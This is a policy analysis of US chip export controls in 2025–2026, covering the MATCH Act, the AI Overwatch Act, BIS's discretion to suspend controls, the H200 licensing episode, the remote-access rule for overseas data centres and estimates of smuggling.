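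The Senate list covers some tools regardless of the result of that test, among them every immersion DUV machine, cryogenic etching tools (which cut deep holes at very low temperatures), cobalt deposition tools, and the tools that make the vertical connections through stacked memory dies. The House text relies more on existing control categories and does not name cryogenic etching.

The stricter ban applies to advanced Chinese fabs, the named chipmakers and all Chinese toolmakers. It covers any item the United States could bring under the EAR, including ordinary parts, and also requires a licence for servicing. Under the Senate text, ASML could not sell an immersion scanner to any Chinese-owned fab, even one that makes simple chips for cars. A Japanese company could sell an ordinary pump containing an American chip to a small fab of that kind, but not to SMIC.

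Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports lawmakers' concern that a Chinese company could order tools for an older fab and later move them to an advanced one. Covering whole companies instead of single plants is meant to prevent this.

Several steps follow if an ally does not align:

1. Under the Senate text, Commerce and State must certify that the ally has not adopted the controls, that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially undermine US national security. Under the House text, they only have to list the countries that have not aligned.
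2. Commerce must then apply US controls to tools from those countries. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, for instance by ending the exclusion for allied exports. It could also restrict the American components inside them, such as the light source of a scanner.
3. Commerce must require a licence for servicing at the covered facilities. The Senate text tells it to deny these licences.
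4. If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, Commerce may lift its own. It must reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened those controls.

The act requires alignment from any country outside the group of concern that makes the listed tools. It does not name these countries, but they probably include South Korea and Germany as well as the Netherlands and Japan. A company that defied the US controls could face fines, lose access to American technology or have assets seized, according to ChinaTalk. That threat is serious for ASML, which could not build its machines without American parts. But carrying it out would also damage the US chip industry, because Intel and Micron buy ASML's machines.

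### Whether allied plants in China are exempt

Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China. To qualify, a plant must exist when the act becomes law and must remain owned and operated by a company that, like its ultimate parent, has its headquarters outside the countries of concern. Samsung's plant in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi and TSMC's in Nanjing all appear to meet these conditions. They would still need their annual US licences, since the exemption applies only to the new controls.

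The status of SK Hynix's second fab in Dalian is less certain. The building exists, but an empty cleanroom might not count as a "fabrication facility". Any plant these companies built later would not qualify, and an exempt plant would lose its protection if its owner sold it to a Chinese company. The exemption therefore reduces what the Korean companies could get for these plants if they decided to leave.

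The exemption also has a gap, because it refers only to exports, while the countrywide controls also apply to transfers within China and servicing. On a strict reading, ASML would need a licence to repair an immersion scanner at SK Hynix's Wuxi plant, even though the countrywide ban would not stop it from selling SK Hynix a new one. Congress presumably did not intend this, because both versions keep most foreign-owned plants out of the stricter ban on servicing.

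A second clause in the Senate text, which could matter more, extends the stricter ban to any entity that has a joint development, research or technology-sharing agreement with a Chinese toolmaker or one of the named chipmakers. The House definition has no such clause. Samsung and SK Hynix have denied testing Chinese tools in ways that broke US rules, but if either company agreed to develop a tool with a Chinese supplier, its plants could come under the ban. The Senate clause gives the Korean companies a strong reason to avoid Chinese suppliers, and may partly explain why Korean analysts expect the act to burden the companies' plants despite the exemption.

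### The European objections

The Dutch government objects most to the act's reach over Dutch companies. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" and said each country was responsible for its own export controls. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports that Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, likewise said that allies should negotiate export controls instead of imposing them on each other, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

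The Netherlands still cooperates with Washington on chips. In June 2026, Sjoerdsma signed a declaration joining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, the same week the Dutch were lobbying Congress against the act (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The disagreement is partly about who sets the controls and partly about how far they should go.

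Some European politicians also complain of a double standard, because the United States wants to stop Dutch machine sales to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. This argument was strong in early 2026, when BIS opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, but it has weakened since Nvidia stopped selling that chip to China and Congress began considering new limits on AI chips alongside the MATCH Act. Russia is also a more pressing security concern for Europeans. The Center for European Policy Analysis, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, doubts that allies who see the main threat differently will readily accept costs to counter China.

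Those costs fall mainly on ASML. It made 29.1% of its sales in China in 2025 and should make about 20% there in 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). IO+ puts the 2025 share at 33%, a figure that may count machines but not servicing. ASML's total revenue was €32.7 billion, so a 29.1% share is about €9.5 billion.

Estimates of the loss vary widely. 葉 cites a JPMorgan forecast that the act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) says up to $9 billion of sales is at risk. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Both versions of the act count installation as servicing, so a full ban would also stop ASML from selling machines that its engineers have to install.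 This may explain why his revenue estimate seems high for repairs alone, when China accounts for only a fifth of sales.

Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does. American toolmakers might nevertheless welcome parts of the act, because Japanese competitors have earned money from work that American firms are not allowed to do. Allied alignment would end that disadvantage, though it would not bring back the American firms' Chinese customers.

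### Would a full block freeze Chinese chipmaking or speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein predicted in April 2026 that the MATCH Act could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level and make existing tools almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further, saying in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to for years.

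Mast's version does not address the machines China already has. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on them before about 2029. The servicing ban is therefore the part of the act most likely to have an early effect.

Bernstein's version is more plausible, at least for logic chips. David Dai of Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Without EUV, SMIC has to print the finest layers of a chip in several passes, which takes more machine time and leaves more room for error. The newspaper reports an industry estimate that only about 40% of chips made this way work, compared with the usual 80%. At that yield, a fab has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of good chips, and each wafer takes longer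 because of the extra passes.

Advanced Chinese production is therefore unusually sensitive to the condition of its scanners. If poorer maintenance cut the running time of China's 340 DUV machines by a tenth, the country would lose the equivalent of 34 machines and could not buy replacements from ASML or Nikon. Worse alignment between passes would further reduce the yield. Both effects would make each chip more expensive without stopping production.

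Dassen predicts the opposite, that the restrictions would push China to develop competing technology faster. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools good enough, or nearly so, for advanced production, although they may process fewer wafers an hour and Chinese companies could not quickly build enough to replace Tokyo Electron's machines.

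This growth took place while Chinese fabs could still buy many Japanese and Dutch tools. China did not need a full block to start replacing foreign suppliers, so the act might add less motivation than Dassen suggests. But a fab that can buy from Tokyo Electron has little reason to put up with a less reliable Chinese machine. If it lost that choice, it would have to buy the Chinese machine and help the maker fix its faults, which would give the maker both revenue and experience. Foreign toolmakers would also lose Chinese sales that help pay for their research.

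China is further behind in lithography, where ChinaTalk considers the technical capability still missing. But a servicing ban might unintentionally help Chinese developers. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that ASML's abandoned machines would probably go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make lithography machines, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Chinese engineers could presumably dismantle a machine now, but they have less reason to sacrifice a working scanner while ASML still maintains it. Seeing how a lens fits into a machine would also leave them far from being able to make the lens.

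Each prediction is probably right about some tools. Cutting off etching and deposition equipment would delay China by perhaps a few years, but it would also give Chinese toolmakers a protected market for products they can nearly match. Cutting off immersion scanners and their maintenance would hold China back for longer, because Chinese companies have the most to learn there. That favours a narrower law than the one before Congress, aimed at scanners, lasers and optics for advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government would also find a narrower demand easier to accept, since it already licenses many of these machines. However, the narrower law would leave American toolmakers shut out of business that Tokyo Electron could continue to do.

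A full block could also take some time to affect its main target, Chinese AI companies. If scanner time became scarce, SMIC would probably keep its best machines for AI processors and cut back on simpler chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Makers of those products, many of them in Europe and Japan, could run short of chips before Chinese AI companies did.

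## How easily can a government waive or reverse the controls?

An ally that copies US controls gives up sales while its controls are in place, and it cannot be sure that the United States will keep its own. Between May and December 2025, the US government abandoned a worldwide rule on AI chips, suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and agreed to let Nvidia sell two previously barred chips to China. Congress did not vote on any of these decisions, but it is now trying to write some of the controls into law.

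### Why BIS can act without notice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act, which President Donald Trump signed in August 2018 as part of the annual defence act. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) lists the most important sections. Section 1753 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and transfers, section 1754 lets it keep a control list and require licences, and section 1762 lets it issue rules without the usual consultation or the wait, normally 30 days, before a final rule takes effect.

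The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets these duties, already makes an exception for military and foreign affairs. The practical argument for exempting export controls is that buyers could use a draft rule to decide what to stockpile. Section 1762 also removes the usual right to court review of an agency's decision, so a company that considers a control arbitrary has few options besides lobbying.

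BIS has the same freedom when it relaxes a control, although the stockpiling argument does not apply. A buyer who expects BIS to lift a control has no reason to stockpile, so the government would lose little by asking for comments first.

BIS can also tighten or loosen the controls without writing a rule. It can tell a company by letter that a product now needs a licence, or announce that it will not enforce a rule it has already published. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the Commerce Department can allow or block advanced chip exports without input from Congress.

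### A worldwide rule that BIS never enforced

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies could have bought freely, but most other countries would have faced a cap of about 790 million TPP each through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

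Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries the rule had placed in a second tier. But BIS did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, so for 18 months exporters relied on an announcement that BIS could have quickly withdrawn.

A company planning a data centre in Malaysia during this period could expect first a national quota, then generally no licence requirement, and then a licence requirement again under the same rule that removed the AI Diffusion Rule.

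### The H20 and H200, barred and then licensed

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023. The chip's TPP is about 2,400, half the main threshold, but it has fast memory, which helps it run finished AI models. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence for China, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. In July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

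Trump then announced in August that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) ties the 15% to the H200, but Trump did not approve that chip until December, so the August announcement must have referred to the H20. Nvidia told investors at the time that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

The H200 is a much faster chip, with a TPP of about 15,800. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. This time the payment was 25%. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other terms that BIS adopted in January 2026. Nvidia could ship to China and Macau at most half the quantity it sold to US customers for domestic use, the sales could not reduce supply to American buyers, and the Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.

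The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications, so the government could not easily charge Nvidia for permission to export. It charged an import duty instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, each H200 had to travel from TSMC in Taiwan to the United States for inspection before going on to China, and the government collected the duty when the chip entered the US. Officials justified the detour as a security check, but it also gave the payment a firmer legal basis.

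The decision appears to have been sudden. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent months preparing tighter controls and thought Trump agreed with them. Then Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called Trump and recommended the sales. US officials told the newspaper that this one call upended the plan.

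China limited the sales more than the US terms did. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s sat undelivered in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

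On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS has not withdrawn the licensing policy, so Nvidia could presumably resume shipments if both governments allowed it.

This record weakens US officials' argument for the sales. According to Tom's Hardware, they hoped that access to the H200 would slow China's effort to make its own AI chips. That depended on Beijing accepting the chips, but it prevented much of the effect by restricting imports and encouraging companies to buy Chinese processors.

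### The Affiliates Rule and China's rare earths

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. Ten days later, China announced export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and polishing materials. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and chipmaking machines depend on many products that contain them.

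The Chinese controls copied the methods of the American ones. A product made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or if its maker had used certain Chinese technology. Chinese officials would review licence applications case by case if the product was for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory with 256 or more layers. Samsung's planned 286-layer NAND would have faced this review in Korea as well as in China.

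Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) describes how the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions. China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. According to National Law Review, this effectively removed some controls China had maintained since 2023.

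BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after it had been in force for six weeks. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, and the rule then returns automatically unless officials act again. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs concluded that the rule might remain a negotiating tool.

On 9 November 2026, the last day of the one-year suspension, BIS published a two-month extension. Bessent had announced on 24 September that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. BIS had still not published a notice of the extension by 28 October, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS did not consider public comments on the rule for either suspension, according to its 2025 notice and Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

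Suppose a Chinese toolmaker on the Entity List owns 60% of a parts supplier in Vietnam that is not itself listed. In October 2025, an American company needed a licence to sell this supplier ordinary pumps. The Affiliates Rule was suspended on 10 November 2025, and since then the company has not needed a licence because of the supplier's ownership. If the suspension lapses, the company will need one again after 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises companies to update their ownership checks anyway, so they do much of the work of complying with a rule that isn't in force.

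China's threat clearly worked against the Affiliates Rule, but BIS kept the older controls on advanced chips, fabs and tools throughout the truce. The truce has not stopped Washington from adding controls either. The rule on remote access to data centres took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump was due to meet Xi at a summit in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

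### The attempt to put the controls into law

In 2025, Congress tried to limit the president's choices. That October, the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, according to Eastland, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December.

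This year lawmakers put three measures into the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027. The AI Overwatch Act deals with exports of AI chips, the MATCH Act with chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act with tracking chips after sale. Several versions of the AI Overwatch Act have differed in how much power they give Congress.

In the House version, Commerce would have to notify Congress before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress would have 30 days to block them by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, which weakens Congress's power to block exports. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates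 under a similar procedure, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which six senators introduced in April, relies more on fixed prohibitions. It would cancel every existing licence to send covered AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The Commerce Department would then have to refuse each new application within one business day, until 14 days after it sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The section on the strategy sets no deadline for sending it, so delay by the department could prolong the ban indefinitely.

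After that, Commerce could license some chips if it gave Congress 30 days' notice, or 60 days in the summer, with a copy of each proposed licence. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the buyer did not support China's military and that the sale would not reduce supply to Americans. The fastest chips would stay under a permanent ban. Applying the bill's thresholds to Nvidia's products gives these results:

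| Chip | Approximate TPP | Treatment under the April text |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | Licence possible after the strategy; covered because of its fast memory |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licence possible after the strategy |
| A new chip as fast as the H200, first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 15,800 | Permanent ban |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Permanent ban |

The third row would stop Nvidia from designing another chip for China just below the limit, as it did with the H20.

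The version that entered the Senate defence bill in July was milder. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips, which would put Trump's existing policy into law. Commerce could still license slower chips, one transaction at a time, after certifying that the exports would not reduce US supply or give unauthorised users remote access. The White House later added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

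On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching all three bills to the final defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would now ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the president signs on 31 December and the ban starts then, it will last until at least the end of June 2028. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, which would now let allied companies service restricted tools with US permission instead of banning them from doing so.

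Negotiators expect to release the final text within days. Until then, it is unclear whether Congress will get a vote on individual licences and whether existing H200 licences will remain valid.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Mint reports that the White House has signalled support for some of the chip measures. But this year's bill has had more trouble than usual. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 and that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version, in both cases mainly because of opposition to the war in Iran. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that party leaders were considering combining the defence bill with a government funding bill to help both pass.

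If the package fails, the chip measures will probably return in 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, supports the measures. China's response may come sooner. Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and the truce suspending its rare-earth controls ends on 10 January.

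### What discretion is good for

The truce with China is the best evidence for leaving the controls to officials. China threatened to restrict supplies that chipmakers everywhere need, and Washington was able to respond within weeks by suspending the Affiliates Rule. If the rule had been a statute without a waiver, Trump would have needed a vote in Congress to make the same offer.

Officials can also correct their own errors quickly, as BIS did with its DRAM test. Under the April text of the AI Overwatch Act, BIS would have had to wait two years after the Victory Strategy before changing the thresholds for AI chips. BIS could probably still have added controls under its older powers, so the delay would mainly have prevented it from relaxing them.

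Congress has made a similar mistake before. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 defence act writes that it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He now thinks this encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts, which they advertised as free of US controls. Congress did not let the president move satellites back to the ordinary control list until January 2013, and the new rules took effect in late 2014.

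The satellite case is a better guide to how long a law can take to repair than to the damage these bills would likely do. The satellite rules applied to sales to allies as well as to China, so they gave European buyers a direct reason to avoid American parts. The AI Overwatch Act, by contrast, would mostly restrict sales to China and a few other countries. The MATCH Act is closer to the satellite case, because it would give toolmakers in Europe and Japan a reason to remove American components where they can.

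### What a statute would fix

The H200 decision shows the main weakness of presidential discretion. If one call can overturn months of work by two departments, companies have good reason to spend money on access to the president. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the bills would stop a future president from trading away the controls "over dinner".

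The president's power to suspend controls can also invite pressure from abroad, because it gives foreign governments a reason to find something to exchange for a suspension, as China did with rare earths. If only Congress could change the controls, pressuring the president would be less useful, although China might retaliate anyway and the dispute would then be harder to end.

An 18-month ban would give allies a clearer idea of what they were joining. The Dutch government can reasonably ask why ASML should lose Chinese customers to enforce a policy that Washington might trade away at the next summit. The ban would only partly address this concern, because it would expire before most of the investments it affects had paid for themselves.

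Some opponents of the AI Overwatch Act object to any limit on the president. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a post claiming the bill was meant to reduce Trump's authority over chip exports, according to Newsmax. The activist Laura Loomer argued that it could let a Democratic House approve sales to China. Under the House version, however, lawmakers could only block licences, not issue them.

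A statute would not guarantee enforcement either. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its US business or face a ban from January 2025, but for about a year Trump told officials not to enforce the law while he arranged a sale. The AI Overwatch Act would similarly depend on the Commerce Department to certify exports and on the president to let the department refuse them.

The case for a statute is therefore strongest for the fastest AI chips, because Congress can define them by a simple threshold and a mistake would mostly cost Nvidia and its competitors some sales. Controls on fabs should be easier to correct, because they depend on technical definitions that BIS has already had to revise. Congress could set the general policy for fabs in law and let officials waive parts of it after public notice. This would preserve some bargaining power while making sudden concessions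 harder.

### A plant with a ten-year plan

Before it buys machines, a foreign chipmaker in China has to judge how long the current rules will last. Suppose Samsung considers an upgrade at Xi'an that costs $1 billion and would earn $250 million a year for ten years. If it were sure of its licences, it would expect to earn $2.5 billion in total.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year, including the first, that US officials refuse to renew the licence and the income stops. The expected total falls to about $1.5 billion, so the upgrade is still worth making. At 20% a year, it falls to about $0.9 billion, which is less than the machines cost. These estimates ignore interest, and a real plant would decline gradually after a refusal. Samsung does not know which probability is closer to the truth, and the US government, which sets the risk, may not know either. This uncertainty would lead a company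 to favour projects that pay back quickly.

A statute could make Samsung's decision easier even if its terms were unfavourable. If the law plainly barred upgrades until 2036, Samsung could run the plant down on schedule and invest the money in Korea. If it plainly allowed them, most of the yearly risk would go away. The bills before Congress do neither. The MATCH Act would leave existing foreign-owned plants dependent on annual licences, and its House text would expire halfway through the plan.

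Vague wording would also be harder to fix in a statute. If the Commerce Department decided that an empty cleanroom at Dalian did not count as an existing plant, SK Hynix could ask it to reconsider. Reversing a clear exclusion in the law would take another act of Congress, and the satellite industry waited over 14 years for Congress to act in its case.

BIS could reduce the uncertainty now by issuing longer licences to the Korean and Taiwanese plants. Their licences last one year, while ordinary BIS export licences usually last four. A four-year licence would give the companies time to finish converting a production line before they had to reapply, though some risk would remain because BIS can suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

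## Can the controls follow a chip after it is sold?

A licence specifies who may receive a chip and for what purpose, but a data-centre chip can run for years after delivery, and its owner can rent it out or resell it during that time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that US export controls assume several abilities they do not provide, such as detecting resale through third countries and keeping barred companies from renting the same computing power. BIS issued its first rule specifically on renting in November 2026. It still relies mostly on paperwork, inspections and prosecutions to police resale.

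### Renting chips abroad

Before the new rule, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent them in Malaysia. A local operator bought and installed the chips, then sold time on them over the internet. The customer sent data and received results, and no chip entered China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that such a service was outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

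Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports that the customers included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that serving them was legal until the US government acted.

BIS now says that some of this business was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule requires a licence for chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS interprets this to cover a data centre abroad where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It wants suppliers who broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. A penalty would be hard to defend, because BIS's own guidance on cloud services seemed to allow the practice.

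### The limit of 12 million TPP

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Subsidiaries count wherever they are. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips these customers can use. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the limit is:

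12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

That is about 95 standard eight-chip servers. With newer hardware, 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four or five of its largest racks, are enough to pass the limit. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the limit.

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS wants to stop these companies from training advanced models on large numbers of rented chips. The limit fits that aim, because 758 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need over ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level above which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled certain AI models themselves. That many chips could still train small models or run finished ones.

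BIS also adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", which are separate sites that share computing work, even if their only connection is digital. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Thailand. If the sites share work, the total is 12.7 million TPP and the operator's suppliers need a licence. If they run independently, each provides only 6.3 million.

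The supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a supplier could benefit from a customer's secrecy.

A customer from an unrestricted country can also trigger the requirement. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers remote access used to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries. A Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client could therefore put the data centre it rents from over the limit.

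The rule on later changes of use is the most direct attempt to follow a chip after its sale. If a Thai data centre buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents half of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their customers about this rule.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will review applications case by case but has not said what factors it will weigh. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that it is also unclear what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence when the 90 days run out.

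A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the products, quantities and parties. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore expand without waiting for the licence a Singaporean competitor would need. The 12 million limit still applies to American-owned data centres abroad.

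### What a Chinese company can still rent

A Chinese company can still rent up to about 750 H100s at one data centre without a licence, if no other restricted customer is using part of the allowance. It can apparently also rent 700 from each of several unrelated operators. Combining these chips for one training run would be slow, and the sites would probably then count as "linked" under the rule. But finished models can answer users' questions from separate sites, so the rule restricts large training runs more than everyday use.

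The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Under the rule, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia but not 1,000 in Malaysia. US officials can presumably get records more easily from an American operator, but BIS has set no comparable limit on what such an operator may rent out.

Another exception covers commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The data centre may provide computing power only for that purpose, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The exception will be hard to police because chips used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model.

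### Enforcing the rule abroad

WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate computing services. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would grant this power explicitly. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it has not become law. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on overseas data centres could reduce the doubt about BIS's authority if Congress passes them.

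BIS must now enforce the rule, which it did not write and may not have wanted. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

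The United States' main leverage over foreign operators is the supply of new chips. An operator that misses the February deadline faces "future export restrictions", and The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce could answer evasion with import restrictions or Entity List designations. The threat of losing supply works better against operators that want to grow, because a data centre can do without new supplies for much longer than a fab can. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study by Cui and colleagues of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 5,000 chips would replace about 23 a year, and could go on serving Chinese customers until its chips were out of date.

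The host governments have promised some help. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country does not enforce other countries' export controls but can facilitate US checks on companies there, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said Singapore knows how data centres within its borders use their chips. But most of the chips Nvidia sells through Singapore never arrive there, so its government can see very little of the trade booked through its companies. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's sales, but only 1% of the chips were used in the country.

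Malaysia has said it will comply. It has promised to tell data centres not to host or serve blacklisted companies, and its trade minister says data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Power use would help officials estimate how many chips a building contains, but it would not show who rents them. Malaysia may have little reason to resist. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports CIMB Bank's worst-case forecast that the restrictions would reduce the country's growth by only 0.19 percentage points in 2027.

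Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave it little help with its own investigation of server sales, despite repeated requests.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

Researchers estimate smuggling by starting from a few known cases and guessing how much went unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. The median is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate does not include rented chips.

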